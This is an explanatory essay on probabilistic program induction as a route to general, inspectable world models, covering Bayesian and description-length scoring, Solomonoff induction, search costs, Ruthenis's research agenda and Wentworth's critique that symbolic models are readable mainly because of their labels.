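# Can probabilistic program induction produce general world models that stay inspectable?

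## What it means to learn a world model as a program

Probabilistic program induction is a family of machine-learning methods that learn by searching for a computer program, usually one that makes random choices. The search favours short programs that explain the data well. The idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction by short programs, and cognitive scientists have since used it to model how people learn a new concept from a few examples. AI researchers are also interested because a person can read a program, test it and change a line that is wrong, which is much harder to do with the millions of numbers inside a neural network. Supporters hope to learn general models of the world as programs, but critics expect the programs either to stay small or to grow until nobody can follow them.

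A world model is a representation that predicts what will happen next from an agent's observations and actions. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out actions before taking them. Researchers now apply the term to very different systems, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) defines it broadly as a learned representation of some aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. This definition doesn't require a neural network, so a program can be a world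 model if it predicts. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) also defines the term by function rather than architecture, and the robotics tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) includes symbolic equations alongside neural networks and video generators.

### Programs that make random choices

A probabilistic program is a program that makes random choices and so defines a probability distribution over what an observer could see. van de Meent, Paige and colleagues (2018), in *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming*, describe it as an ordinary program with two extra abilities: it can draw a value at random, and it can condition on an observation. This one models a coin of unknown bias that has landed heads once:

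```
bias  = sample(any value from 0 to 1, all equally likely)
first = sample(heads with probability bias)
observe(first == heads)
next  = sample(heads with probability bias)
return next
```

Suppose we run the program many times and discard every run in which the first toss comes up tails. The runs that remain are more likely to have drawn a high bias. Observing heads raises the chance that the bias exceeds 0.7 from 30% to 51%, and the predicted probability of heads on the next toss is 2/3. A little algebra gives the exact answer for this model, but van de Meent and colleagues warn that most programs have no such formula, so software has to estimate the distribution from samples.

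*Probabilistic programming, program induction, and language of thought models*, a set of lecture slides by Lake and Gureckis, gives a slightly bigger example, a program that models table tennis. The program draws each player's strength once and keeps it across games. In each game, every player has a 10% chance of being lazy, and a lazy player contributes half their strength. The team with the larger total wins. Conditioning the program on a list of results gives an estimate of each player's strength that makes some allowance for off days. The advantage of a program is that the same few lines work for any players in any teams, whereas a Bayesian network (a fixed graph of variables and their dependencies) needs a new graph for every line-up.

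In both examples, a person wrote the program and the computer inferred only the values inside it. Program induction, also called program synthesis from examples, infers the program itself from data by searching through combinations of building blocks. *LILO* (2023), a paper on learning these building blocks, calls the set of them a domain-specific language, which is a small programming language suited to one kind of problem.

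### Scoring a program

Many programs fit any given data. One of them simply contains the data and prints it out, and as Palmarini, Lucas and Siddharth (2023), in *Bayesian Program Learning by Decompiling Amortized Knowledge*, point out, such a program explains nothing and does not extend to new cases. Bayes' rule supplies a way to choose:

P(program | data) ∝ P(data | program) × P(program)

The left side is the posterior, the probability of the program once the data are in. On the right are the likelihood, which is the probability that the program would produce exactly these data, and the prior, which is the program's probability before any data. The usual prior is 2 to the power of minus the program's length in bits, so every extra bit of code halves it. Taking the negative logarithm (base 2) of both sides turns the product into a sum:

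−log₂ P(program | data) = length of program − log₂ P(data | program) + constant

The constant depends only on the data, so it is the same for every program. The middle term can also be measured in bits, because an ideal code needs −log₂ p bits to write down something of probability p. The right side is therefore the number of bits needed to write down the program plus the data given the program. This sum is the description length, and the program with the highest posterior minimizes it. Vitányi and Li (2008) derive the same sum from Bayes' rule in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald treats minimizing it as a principle of inference in its own right. The Bayesian and description-length methods are mathematically the same here and differ only in vocabulary.

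Suppose a coin lands HTHTHT and so on. A "fair coin" program takes 5 bits to write, plus 1 bit to encode each toss, because it gives either outcome a probability of one half. A "strict alternation" program takes 12 bits to write but predicts every toss exactly, so the tosses need no additional bits. Each bit by which one program's total is shorter doubles the odds in favor of that program.

| Tosses seen | Fair coin (bits) | Strict alternation (bits) | Odds | Chance that the next toss continues the pattern |
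|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 12 | 128 to 1 for the coin | 0.50 |
| 4 | 9 | 12 | 8 to 1 for the coin | 0.56 |
| 7 | 12 | 12 | even | 0.75 |
| 10 | 15 | 12 | 8 to 1 for alternation | 0.94 |

Ten tosses provide enough evidence to justify the longer program, but four do not. The last column averages the two programs' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and the result differs from what either program alone would predict. Vitányi and Li stress that, in general, the best single hypothesis need not give the best prediction. Even in this toy case, readability therefore requires a small sacrifice, because someone who wants one program to read has to drop the others and the uncertainty they represented.

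If the eleventh toss breaks the pattern, the strict program gives the data a probability of zero, and no later evidence can raise that probability. The natural fix is a program that alternates but occasionally slips. Suppose this program takes 16 bits to write and allows a slip with probability 1/8. After twenty tosses with a single slip, its total is about 22.7 bits, compared with 25 for the fair coin. This is the practical reason for including random choices in the programs. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach to predicting people's actions in a grid world. Their programs are deterministic, but the scoring leaves a small probability for every action that a program did not predict.

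The 12-bit figure depends on the choice of language, though. A language with alternation among its building blocks might write the same program in 6 bits, and the tie would then come after a single toss. This matters little with plenty of data. Grünwald cites the invariance theorem, which says that switching between two general-purpose languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, however long the data. With small samples, he adds, the winner may depend on arbitrary details of syntax. The choice of language therefore matters most when learning from a few examples, which is supposed to be the strength of program induction.

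### The ideal learner and why nobody can run it

Solomonoff's universal induction replaces the small language with every program that a general-purpose computer could run. It weights each program by its length, as above, and predicts with the weighted average. Sterkenburg (2026) proves in *Solomonoff induction* that a mixture of this kind falls behind any predictor inside it by at most a fixed number of bits over the whole sequence. That number is the negative logarithm of the predictor's starting weight. If the weight is 2 to the minus 12, the total shortfall is at most 12 bits, even after a million observations.

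No computer can carry this out. Finding the shortest program for arbitrary data is impossible because some candidates run forever and no general test identifies which ones. Hilary Putnam's diagonal argument, which Sterkenburg restates, also rules out any computable substitute that would eventually learn every computable sequence. Given any computable predictor, a program can build a sequence by computing the predictor's next prediction at each step, then writing a symbol to which it assigned a probability of one half or less. The sequence is computable because a program produces it, but the predictor never learns it.

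*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) classes the ideal scheme as semi-computable, meaning that some program gets steadily closer to the right answer but may never finish. Sterkenburg shows that this is true of the underlying probabilities of whole sequences but not of the predictions. Approximations of the predictions eventually converge, but a later one can be worse than an earlier one.

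People disagree about how useful the ideal is for building real systems. Jha and colleagues cite it to justify calling the search for minimal programs "theoretically optimal for generalization". Sterkenburg argues that any computable method loses the guarantee, and that any method counts as an approximation to the ideal under a suitable choice of universal computer. He seems right. A preference for short programs is a sensible bias, but how well it works depends on whether the programming language can express the true regularities in short programs.

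### Why the search explodes

Even with a modest language and a clear score, finding the program can take an impractical amount of search. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes the difficulty of search as roughly proportional to breadth raised to the power of depth, where depth is the size of the whole program and breadth is the number of plausible building blocks at each step. With ten choices per step, there are 100,000 programs of five parts and 10²⁰ programs of twenty parts. A machine testing a billion programs a second would need about 3,000 years to test all the longer ones. In the paper's own example, brute-force search for a list-sorting program with 32 function calls would take more than 10⁷² years. The number of programs grows faster per level of nesting than per part, because each new level can double the number of parts. In the drawing language of *Prospective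 Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026), four levels allow more than a million programs.

There are two broad ways to reduce this search, and Palmarini and colleagues describe how they conflict. A guide that recognises promising branches reduces breadth. Library learning reduces depth by finding pieces of code that recur in solved problems and adding them to the language as new building blocks, so that a program such as f(f(n)) becomes g(n). But each new block also increases breadth, because it adds an option at every step. Suppose ten new blocks shorten the twenty-part program above to ten parts but raise the choices per step from ten to twenty. The number of possible programs falls from 10²⁰ to about 10¹³, which is roughly ten million times smaller but still very large.

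Building the language by hand also works, and this approach produced the practical successes. But Palmarini and colleagues note that systems built this way typically fail on tasks their designers did not anticipate.

### What "inspectable" means

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls interpretability an ill-defined concept that people often mistake for a single property. The term "inspectable" can cause the same confusion unless we split it into three properties: readable, grounded and checkable.

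A program is readable if a person can follow its code, but readability comes in degrees. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) distinguishes understanding a model as a whole from understanding its components. With a long program, a person may understand each function but be unable to hold all of them in mind at once.

Grounding is the correspondence between a symbol in the model and the thing in the world that people take it to stand for. A program is grounded when they know that this correspondence holds. The table-tennis program has a variable called `strength`. Renaming it `x7` would not change any prediction, so the name is not evidence of what the variable represents. The match results support only a quantity that belongs to a player, lasts from game to game and makes winning more likely, which could be strength or a better bat. A person who writes a program at least has something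 in mind when naming a variable, but a learned program may have helpful names that nobody chose to describe anything.

A program is checkable if people can test its predictions. One way is a replay check, which runs the program on recorded actions and compares its predictions with what was recorded. People can do this without reading the program, but the check covers only the kinds of situation in the record.

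A neural world model, by contrast, is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. It takes the current state and an action and returns a predicted next state, and training adjusts the parameters until the predictions fit the data. Some models predict future images or sensor readings directly, while others predict a compressed hidden state, which *World Models* (2026) describes as usually less computationally demanding and more useful for planning. Both kinds can be checked by replay, as a program can, but neither is readable in the ordinary sense, because no line of code states a rule and no designer assigned a meaning to any single parameter. Whether that matters depends on the model's purpose. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, weaker interpretability can be acceptable in a model built mainly for prediction if its simulations are accurate and controllable.

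A program can be easy to inspect even when the process that found it is not. In the system of Jha and colleagues, a language model writes many candidate programs in Python, which are then weighted by Bayes' rule. The programs are short and legible, but the language model is a neural network with billions of parameters. Its opacity matters less because anyone can check a candidate against the data without trusting the model that proposed it. However, the finished program doesn't show which alternatives the search never tried. In the coin example, if the search never proposes alternation, the fair coin is still the best candidate after ten tosses, at 15 bits, and its code shows no sign of a problem.

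## The case that learned world models can be both general and readable

The best evidence that learned world models can be both general and readable comes from people. Children learn languages, games and customs that nobody could have built into them in advance, often from a handful of examples, and they can explain some of what they learn. If that knowledge has the form of programs, then people already have general world models made of programs, and the remaining task is to build one in a computer.

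### What human learning suggests

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, distinguish two approaches to intelligence. Pattern recognition treats prediction as primary, and learning means finding features associated with the right label or a high reward across a large set of training data. In model-building, a learner focuses on what causes what, then uses the resulting model to explain events, imagine alternatives and plan. For example, a child watching an expert play an unfamiliar video game might assume that the figure on the screen wants rewards and avoids harm, and so work out which objects are good and which are bad. Lake and colleagues attribute such fast learning to an early grasp of physics and other minds, to building new ideas out of old parts, and to earlier learning that makes later learning easier. Programs suit the last two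 well because functions can be combined and reused on new problems.

Kinship shows what such knowledge might look like. *The Child as Hacker* (Rule, Tenenbaum and Piantadosi, 2020) starts from a long list of who is related to whom and rewrites it as a few basic facts plus rules, such as the rule that a parent's brother is an uncle. The full list follows from these, and the rules also work for other families and can be read by anyone. The paper writes Mendel's laws of inheritance as a probabilistic program, because parents' traits don't strictly determine a child's. *Bayesian Models of Conceptual Development* (Ullman and Tenenbaum, 2020) applies the idea to infants' core knowledge of the world and to the way children build theories much as scientists do. It treats learning in both settings as program induction with limited resources, and discusses the prospects for a single account that would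 also cover scientific theories.

Pitt, Leib and colleagues (2026), in *Children use algorithm induction to discover patterns in data*, tested 141 children aged 3 to 13 in the United States and among the Tsimane', an indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon. In one experiment, a researcher moved colored balls into bins according to a rule, stopped after four steps and let the child continue. The team then tried to predict each of the child's moves from the others. For 95 of 97 children, short programs predicted the moves better than models that tracked only how often moves occurred or which ones followed each other. Among children who had not yet mastered counting, the best programs were right 90% of the time. In a second experiment, 43 Tsimane' children had to recreate a pattern with different shapes and sometimes at a greater length, so they could not just copy it. Of their responses, 45%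 exactly matched one of the researchers' target answers.

These results are good evidence that children learn rules as well as associations. They are weaker evidence for programs specifically, because the rival models used no more than three moves at a time, and a neural network might beat those models too. Pitt and colleagues don't claim that children's minds work the way their software does, and they accept that other building blocks might fit the data equally well. Lake and colleagues also expect that future neural networks may acquire intuitive physics and causal reasoning. Even if children do think in programs, the programs in their heads aren't yet text that other people can read, and the researchers' software wrote the readable ones.

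### From human minds to a readable model of the world

Thane Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* (2025) is the most explicit attempt to close that gap. Ruthenis works on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, and wants a world model powerful enough to help solve the problem of controlling advanced AI. It might, for example, contain the knowledge needed to interpret neural networks or enhance human intelligence. The model would have no goals of its own, and reading it would be like working through a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook. The proposal leaves the learning method open, so it isn't strictly probabilistic program induction, but it has the same aim and preference for short descriptions.

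People can hold only a few things in working memory at once, yet they reason about cells, economies and large programs. They do this by chunking, which means breaking something into parts, understanding each part, and then understanding the whole in terms of the parts. They also work downwards from the whole. To work out how a geopolitical event affected an acquaintance's job, someone can start with the economy, narrow the question to one company and ignore all the others. Ruthenis infers from this that people can understand their own world models, and that they can understand the world in steps that are each simple given the earlier ones.

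Ruthenis then attributes the success of chunking to the world itself, where a few high-level facts capture what many low-level details have in common. A follow-up post, *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* (2025), uses the example of a dog. We can tell that an animal is a dog from its skull, bark or DNA alone, and once we know that, learning one of these details does little more to help us predict the others.

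Compression takes advantage of what things have in common. The shortest description of many dogs, for example, states their common features once and then lists how each dog differs. Applying this at every level produces a hierarchy. A sufficiently powerful compression process, given enough varied data, should therefore find the structure that people rely on, without anyone having to define "understandable".

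The hierarchy could still be written in a code that nobody can decipher, so Ruthenis proposes measuring its length in a language people already know, such as Python. The shortest description might introduce unfamiliar concepts, or even a new language, but their definitions would count towards the total length. The shortest way to define a difficult concept should be to build it from simpler ones. A neural network would be a long definition, because every parameter adds to the length. A reader who met an unfamiliar term could trace its definition back to plain Python, then work forward again in small steps.

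### What Ruthenis has and has not worked out

Ruthenis concedes that learning by symbolic search has failed. The space of symbolic structures is hard to search, and researchers who try to make it easier end up with something close to a neural network. But Ruthenis argues that only the output has to be symbolic, and the process that finds it can take any form. This is a fair argument, and in Jha and colleagues' system, a neural network already proposes programs that people can read, though on a small scale. The argument still leaves Ruthenis's agenda without a learning method.

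Ruthenis offers two reasons to think that the amount of computation would be manageable: human brains build such models with a reasonable amount of it, and, by the invariance theorem, a change of language adds only a fixed overhead. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because the theorem limits the added length of the program but not the time it takes to find a short one.

The agenda divides the remaining work into three subproblems. "Abstraction-learning" means finding the high-level concept when we already know which low-level variables it summarizes. Ruthenis calls the theory well developed and the problem highly tractable. "Truesight" means recognizing a known concept when the details underneath it change. For example, Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and a shape called a glider moves across the grid, so no fixed set of cells is the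 glider. Ruthenis claims to have a solid conceptual understanding of truesight but has not yet formalized it. "Dataset-assembly" means working out how to divide raw data into examples of the same thing. Ruthenis has only preliminary ideas for this subproblem. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3* (2025) explains that it is needed because learning concepts requires truesight, which in turn requires already knowing the concepts.

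Even abstraction-learning is far from practical. The procedure in *Part 1* computes a variable for every subset of the low-level variables. Thirty variables have more than a billion subsets, and a photograph has millions of pixels. Ruthenis acknowledges that a practical version would need shortcuts for choosing which subsets to try.

One commenter on *Research Agenda*, who works on program induction, thought the plan would need a major revolution in that field or even a complete solution to it. Ruthenis answered that big advances often come from outside a field, as when cars made fast travel possible without better horses. The commenter replied that program-induction researchers already use neural networks and hierarchical representations, and asked how Ruthenis's approach was different. Ruthenis offered to answer privately, since methods for powerful compression could also speed up dangerous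 AI. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but it means outsiders can't assess the most important part of the plan.

Ruthenis published all five posts on the agenda between 22 and 26 September 2025, and the last is the newest on Ruthenis's list of posts. In the profile on that page, Ruthenis describes the agenda as current work and asks for funding.

### Whether the shortest code is readable

These two lines of Python give the number of days in month m of a non-leap year. The symbol `//` divides and drops the remainder, while `%` keeps only the remainder.

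```
[31,28,31,30,31,30,31,31,30,31,30,31][m-1]
28+(m+m//8)%2+2%m+1//m*2
```

The second line is shorter than the first, at 24 characters to 42, but much harder to read. Part of it captures a real regularity in how long and short months alternate, including the shift in August. The rest is a trick that relies on `2%m`, which happens to be 0 for January and February and 2 for every later month. The last term then adds the two days that January is missing. If the figure for June were wrong, anyone could correct the first line by changing one number, but no part of the second line stands for June.

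Compression encourages code golf, the practice of writing a program in as few characters as possible. The shortest program must look almost random, because if it contained enough repetition, a compressed copy with a small unpacking routine would be shorter. Readable code is full of repetition, which is why source files shrink so much when zipped.

Ruthenis expects some code golf and thinks practical adjustments could reduce it, which is probably right. For example, the readable line above becomes the shorter one if we count each number, variable and operation as one unit instead of counting characters. But then someone has to choose a measure that makes readable programs shorter, and that choice depends on a human standard of readability. The compression argument was attractive because it seemed to make such a standard unnecessary.

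The cognitive scientists' account of good code also counts against equating short with readable. Rule and colleagues list 16 qualities that programmers and learners value, with "concise" and "clear" as separate entries. They argue that effective real-world systems depend more on managing complexity than on being short. Their main example is how children learn to add. A child working out 2 + 3 counts out two fingers, then three, then all five. This method is accurate and concise, so it would count as a solution in most recent models of learning as programming. But children go on to find a faster method, starting from the larger number and counting up. They also keep the old method and choose between the two, although a program with only one method would be shorter.

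A commenter on *Part 3* made the related point that textbooks are written to teach as well as to be brief, and suggested studying a practical problem such as intelligence enhancement directly. Ruthenis replied that general methods often beat specialized ones, as large language models did in language processing. That answers the suggestion but not the point about teaching. A good textbook repeats itself and gives examples, and the shortest description would leave most of that out.

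Measuring length in Python also doesn't rule out neural networks. A network with a million parameters of 16 bits each adds two megabytes to the description. If it shortens the encoding of a dataset of hundreds of gigabytes by more than that, including it makes the total description shorter, and it should be kept unless something readable does better. Ruthenis assumes that something readable will do better, but that is the point in dispute, and the choice of language can't settle it.

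The shortest description also may not be the hierarchy Ruthenis wants. For example, whether two fair coin tosses match is a fact about the pair that neither toss reveals alone, and Ruthenis wants the hierarchy to include such facts. But the two tosses already take 2 bits to record, so adding the match as a separate item makes 3. In *Part 1*, Ruthenis calls this a "fatal problem/small inconvenience" and hopes to resolve it by treating such facts as information about what type of system is present. A similar difficulty arises in physics. If the universe's basic laws and starting state are simple, they make up the shortest description of its history, and that description doesn't mention high-level things like dogs. One possible answer is that predicting further ahead requires specifying the starting state ever more precisely, so at some point stating the high-level facts takes fewer bits. This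 is plausible, but nobody has worked it out in detail.

Another commenter on *Part 1* pointed out that no algorithm can find the shortest description of arbitrary data. Ruthenis answered that the world is a special case, with structure that an algorithm can exploit. This is a reasonable defense of compression, which can be useful without being perfect. It is a weaker defense of readability, because the argument that definitions will be simple depends on their being the shortest ones available. An imperfect search could stop at a description that is short but opaque.

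### Whether human intuition is symbolic

Critics of the human example point out that people often can't explain what they know. Native speakers follow grammar rules they can't state, and experienced scientists can sense which projects are promising but struggle to put that sense into words. Someone who hears that a large box is inside a smaller one notices the problem without proving anything about volumes. Ruthenis answers that every concept people can call to mind and reason with, including all of science and technology, is an example of a symbolic world model. In *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis adds that human models may be only "symbolic enough", and that an external model would meet the standard if people understood it as well as their own.

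Science is a biased sample of human knowledge, however. Researchers can build on one another's work only if they can communicate it, so science mostly accumulates what people managed to put into words. The hunches that led to it often stay private, and people can use the concept of a cat without being able to say how they recognize one. The human example shows that a general world model can have a large readable part, but not that the whole model can be readable, which is what Ruthenis ultimately expects. One critic guessed, very tentatively, that a model only as understandable as a person's own would be about four generations of language models behind an unrestricted one.

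### Large models that people can already read

A more practical argument relies on existing large simulators rather than on psychology or compression. The Unity game engine models physical objects, Pixar's RenderMan models how light forms an image, and GLEAMviz models how epidemics spread through populations. Each may be too complex for any one person to understand in full, but programmers can read and change individual parts. Supporters conclude that a symbolic model can be large and useful and still be far more interpretable than a neural network.

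Ruthenis made a similar point in reply to a commenter on *Research Agenda*, who had cited Shane Legg's 2006 theorem that more powerful computable predictors must also be more complex. Ruthenis wrote that Wikipedia is far too complex to hold in mind but still easy to use, because readers look up only the articles they need. The reply is sound, since the theorem limits how small a predictor can be, and a large one may still divide into parts that people can understand separately.

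But people wrote Wikipedia and the simulators for other people to read and maintain. They chose the names, divided the work into modules or articles, and cleaned up parts that had become confusing. These examples show that large models can be readable when their makers work at it. A learning process that rewards only accuracy and brevity is under no comparable pressure to produce clear output. Supporters of the simulator argument also accept that program synthesis is still far from reproducing what human programmers do.

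The simulators are also specialized, and Ruthenis's answers to two other commenters on *Research Agenda* would make a world model more specialized too. One commenter argued that a good world model needs an agent with goals, because there is endless detail to learn about anything, even wrinkled shirts, and only something with goals can decide what matters. Ruthenis replied that people could choose data about the phenomenon they care about. The other worried that a world model would have to simulate the agents in the world, and that some of them might try to influence the people using the model. Ruthenis suggested leaving agents out of the data and modeling only biology or physics, which might be enough for medical research. Both replies are sensible, but they give up much of the generality, and a model without agents could not predict what people will do.

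## The case that a large learned program is as opaque as a neural network

Renaming `strength` to `x7` in the table-tennis program changes none of its predictions. John Wentworth (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that people find symbolic models in general readable mostly because the labels are in English, even though the labels don't affect what the models compute.

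### The sprinkler model without its labels

Wentworth's example is a small causal model in the style of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The season affects how likely it is to rain and how likely someone is to run the sprinkler. Rain or the sprinkler can wet the sidewalk, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. Here is the model as a probabilistic program, with random strings in place of the names:

```
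k3 = sample(one of four values)
q8 = sample(yes or no, with a chance that depends on k3)
m1 = sample(yes or no, with a chance that depends on k3)
w2 = sample(yes or no, with a chance that depends on q8 and m1)
z5 = sample(yes or no, with a chance that depends on w2)
```

A computer runs this exactly as it would run the version with English names. Wentworth points out that the same mathematics could describe something else entirely, such as how well a person sleeps:

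| Variable | As a model of a sidewalk | As a model of sleep |
|---|---|---|
| `k3` | season | season |
| `q8` | rain | warm bedroom |
| `m1` | sprinkler | exercise |
| `w2` | wet sidewalk | good sleep |
| `z5` | slippery sidewalk | productive next day |

A reader who knows that the program is about a sidewalk still can't be sure whether `q8` or `m1` represents rain. Knowing that rain is more common in spring and sprinklers in summer would help only if the reader also knew which of the four values of `k3` represents spring.

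Wentworth sees interpretability as the task of connecting a model's internal symbols to things in the world. In a neural network, that might mean finding a neuron that responds reliably to trees. In a symbolic model, it would mean showing that a variable called "tree" really tracks trees, without relying on its name. Wentworth thinks we are no better at the second task than at the first. We may even be lucky that neural networks are winning, because their unlabeled parts make our ignorance obvious.

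### McDermott's warning about names

The objection is much older than today's neural networks. Drew McDermott's 1976 paper "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" describes bad habits in AI research, including the "wishful mnemonic", which the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's explains as naming code after what the programmer would like it to do. The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes McDermott's example of a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND. McDermott says this researcher is "merely begging the question" and should instead call the loop G0034 and see whether anyone still believes that it understands something.

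McDermott applied the same test to stored facts, such as an entry recording that happiness is a state of mind. If we rename STATE-OF-MIND as G1073, the entry records only that happiness is a G1073, which "looks much more dubious". Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You* replaces every name. A reader can't tell whether G1071(G1072, G1073) concerns hamburgers, apples or happiness, and the English names "don't grow back" once deleted. Wentworth's description of the sprinkler labels as "suggestively-named LISP tokens" echoes this essay (Lisp is a programming language long popular in AI research).

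McDermott and Wentworth made different criticisms, though. McDermott complained that programs did less than their names suggested. Somebody had typed in the entry about happiness, and the program contained nothing else about it. A variable in a learned program usually survives the search because it improves the predictions or shortens the code, so it probably does track something in the data. Wentworth doubts whether people know what it tracks.

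### What the label argument leaves standing

Renaming removes only grounding, one of the three properties that make a model inspectable. The structure is still readable. In the program above, `k3` can affect `z5` only through `w2`, so anyone who knows `w2` can ignore `k3` when predicting `z5`. A person can see this in the code and test it against records without knowing that the program is about a sidewalk. In a more realistic case, given by a commenter on Wentworth's post, a programmer might recognize that a stretch of unlabeled code computes a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, and replace it with a standard library function without learning what the signal was.

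Predictions also remain as testable as a neural network's, and some variables still have known meanings. Another commenter objected that variables come with labels because the data do. If `q8` holds readings from a rain gauge, whoever installed the gauge knows what `q8` is and can label it. The season might come from a calendar, and the sprinkler's state from a sensor on its valve. This is a good reply for measured quantities, but a neural network's inputs have known meanings too. The dispute is about hidden variables, such as a player's strength, which a model has to infer. A general world model would need many of these, because most concepts people use have no column of data.

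Readable code can also help with hidden variables. In *All of Alex Khripin's Comments + Replies*, Khripin imagines a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels. Anyone who reads the code can predict that it will fail in a deciduous forest in winter, so Khripin calls the detector interpretable but not robust. Wentworth replies that it isn't interpretable, because it doesn't reliably track trees and people who treat it as a tree detector will make mistakes.

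They use one word for two properties, readability and grounding. The detector is readable, but it isn't grounded as a detector of trees. Khripin has the better case on the practical question, since we discover that the detector's name is wrong by reading the code. But this works only if we can trace a variable's definition back to a measurement in a reasonable number of steps. As programs grow and the chains of definitions lengthen, reading becomes a weaker check on the names.

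### The argument from size

Steve Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, thought that Wentworth's title was too strong but that the underlying worry was correct. He imagined a problem that a neural network needs N unlabeled parameters to solve and a probabilistic program needs only M, where M is plausibly far smaller than N. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the program is obviously easier to understand. If M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, the program is a thousand times smaller, but both are too large for anyone to read.

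Byrnes expects a general world model to be at the large end of this range. It would have to include the usual color of tires, the custom against wearing white after Labor Day, and a sense of when to try a particular inequality in a math problem. Byrnes suggests it might be a billion times more complicated than a program that models handwritten characters. In a 2026 exchange, Byrnes imagined a model with 10 million unlabeled nodes and a billion connections. One connection means that a certain brand of tire often comes with a certain style of hubcap, but nobody knows that. Reading the connections at one per second would take about 32 years. Byrnes also estimates that an agent working at human speed would edit its model about five times a second, so any copy under study would soon be out of date.

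Writing a model as a program instead of a neural network might not make it easier to understand. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (1a3orn, 2023) argues that neural networks are hard to interpret mainly because of what they have learned, rather than because it is stored as matrices of numbers. A model trained on all human text has to represent everything people write about, which would be hard to understand in any form.

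A simple learning algorithm also does not guarantee a simple result. In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Cole Wyeth (2025) thinks that someone could write a fairly short algorithm for intelligence, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. Likewise, in program induction, a person can perfectly understand the one-line rule for scoring programs while knowing nothing about the enormous program it selects.

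Another commenter on Wentworth's post doubted that M would usually be much smaller than N, arguing that a flexible probabilistic program generally needs about as many parameters as a neural network. The commenter made exceptions for processes that people already understand well enough to constrain the model tightly, as in a physics experiment, and for data so noisy that a simple model captures everything anyone could extract from them. If the commenter is right, many of the short programs in this field are short because their subjects are simple or because people had already worked out most of the structure. But nobody has built the large programs that would test this claim or Byrnes's figure of a trillion.

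The pseudonymous writer Gwern proposed the maxim "Any model simple enough to be interpretable is too simple to be useful." Taken literally, this is false, since even a program that recognizes handwritten characters is useful. Byrnes called the maxim an exaggeration for this reason in a reply in *All of xuan's Comments + Replies*, and would replace "useful" with "sufficient for AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities).

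Tan Zhi Xuan, who works on probabilistic programming, had rejected the original maxim by pointing to large simulators that people have written and can still read in parts. These are good counterexamples to Gwern's version but not to Byrnes's, since none is close to a general model. Byrnes complained that Xuan kept comparing programs with neural networks, when the worry was that neither would be readable by the time AI became general. Still, the amended maxim is a prediction with little direct evidence, and it is hard to refute because no success in a narrow domain can count against it. It also assumes that an interpretable model has to be simple, which the simulators Xuan cited are not.

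### Whether the difference is one of degree or of kind

One of Wentworth's critics suggested that interpretability depends on how people build a model. They can train the whole system at once for its final performance, or train each piece for a job people have defined, such as finding lane boundaries for a self-driving car. They can also keep the model separate from the software that plans with it. If most of the computation then goes into planning, a much smaller model with simpler concepts may be enough. Wentworth agreed that a probabilistic model would be quantitatively more interpretable for the same system, but maintained that the central problem of matching internal parts to the world was basically the same. The critic accepted that the difference was mostly one of degree and wasn't sure it was large.

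Even if a large learned program is only somewhat less opaque than a neural network, the difference can matter a lot. A program-synthesis researcher in the same discussion cited work that approximates complex models with decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions. Asked whether a tree that imitated GPT-3, an early large language model, would be readable, the researcher replied that being able to trace a decision through the tree would be a victory over neural networks. A balanced tree with a million endpoints has only about 20 yes-or-no questions on each path, so a person could follow any one decision in minutes if the questions made sense, but would still struggle to predict what the tree would do in an unfamiliar case.

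A more pessimistic commenter imagined that 1,000 units of interpretability separate today's large models from models that we could trust with critical decisions. The commenter guessed that converting a neural network into a Bayesian network with every node correctly labeled, and perhaps 10% to 20% less complexity, would gain between one and five of those units. This estimate assumes all the grounding that Wentworth says we lack, yet the commenter still expected the model to be too large for us to understand. That suggests good labels alone would not make large program models inspectable.

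A better argument for a difference in kind is that an AI system based on a large Bayesian network gets its answers by running a known inference procedure over explicit local relationships, whereas a trained neural network might be doing almost any kind of computation. One critic argued that the extra structure leaves less room for dangerous computations and gives people less to inspect. Wentworth argued that discovering that a neural network was performing Bayesian inference on some big Bayesian network would be enormous progress, even if the big network remained mysterious. People who use a Bayesian network directly already know that their system works this way. Wentworth partly accepted the argument for a difference in kind, but noted that a Bayesian network without its inference procedure is a circuit of local connections, like a neural network.

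This advantage shrinks as the modeling language becomes more powerful. A Bayesian network only relates a fixed set of variables, but a program in a general-purpose language can contain loops, a planner or an entire neural network. We can understand how the software performs inference over such a program and still know little about what the program computes. Restricting the language restores the advantage but may exclude some of what a general model needs to express.

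People can also design the language so that its structure is meaningful. Xuan distinguishes structural interpretability from informative names, and reports that most program-synthesis systems have something like the former because people designed the space of possible programs. In a language for time series, for example, the building blocks might be a linear trend, a repeating cycle and a sudden change, so any program made from them describes the series in terms that people understand. Even if the blocks had random names, anyone could soon work out what each one meant by running it and looking at the output. This is a good answer to Wentworth as long as programs use the original blocks, but it is weaker for systems with library learning, where the computer adds blocks that no person chose.

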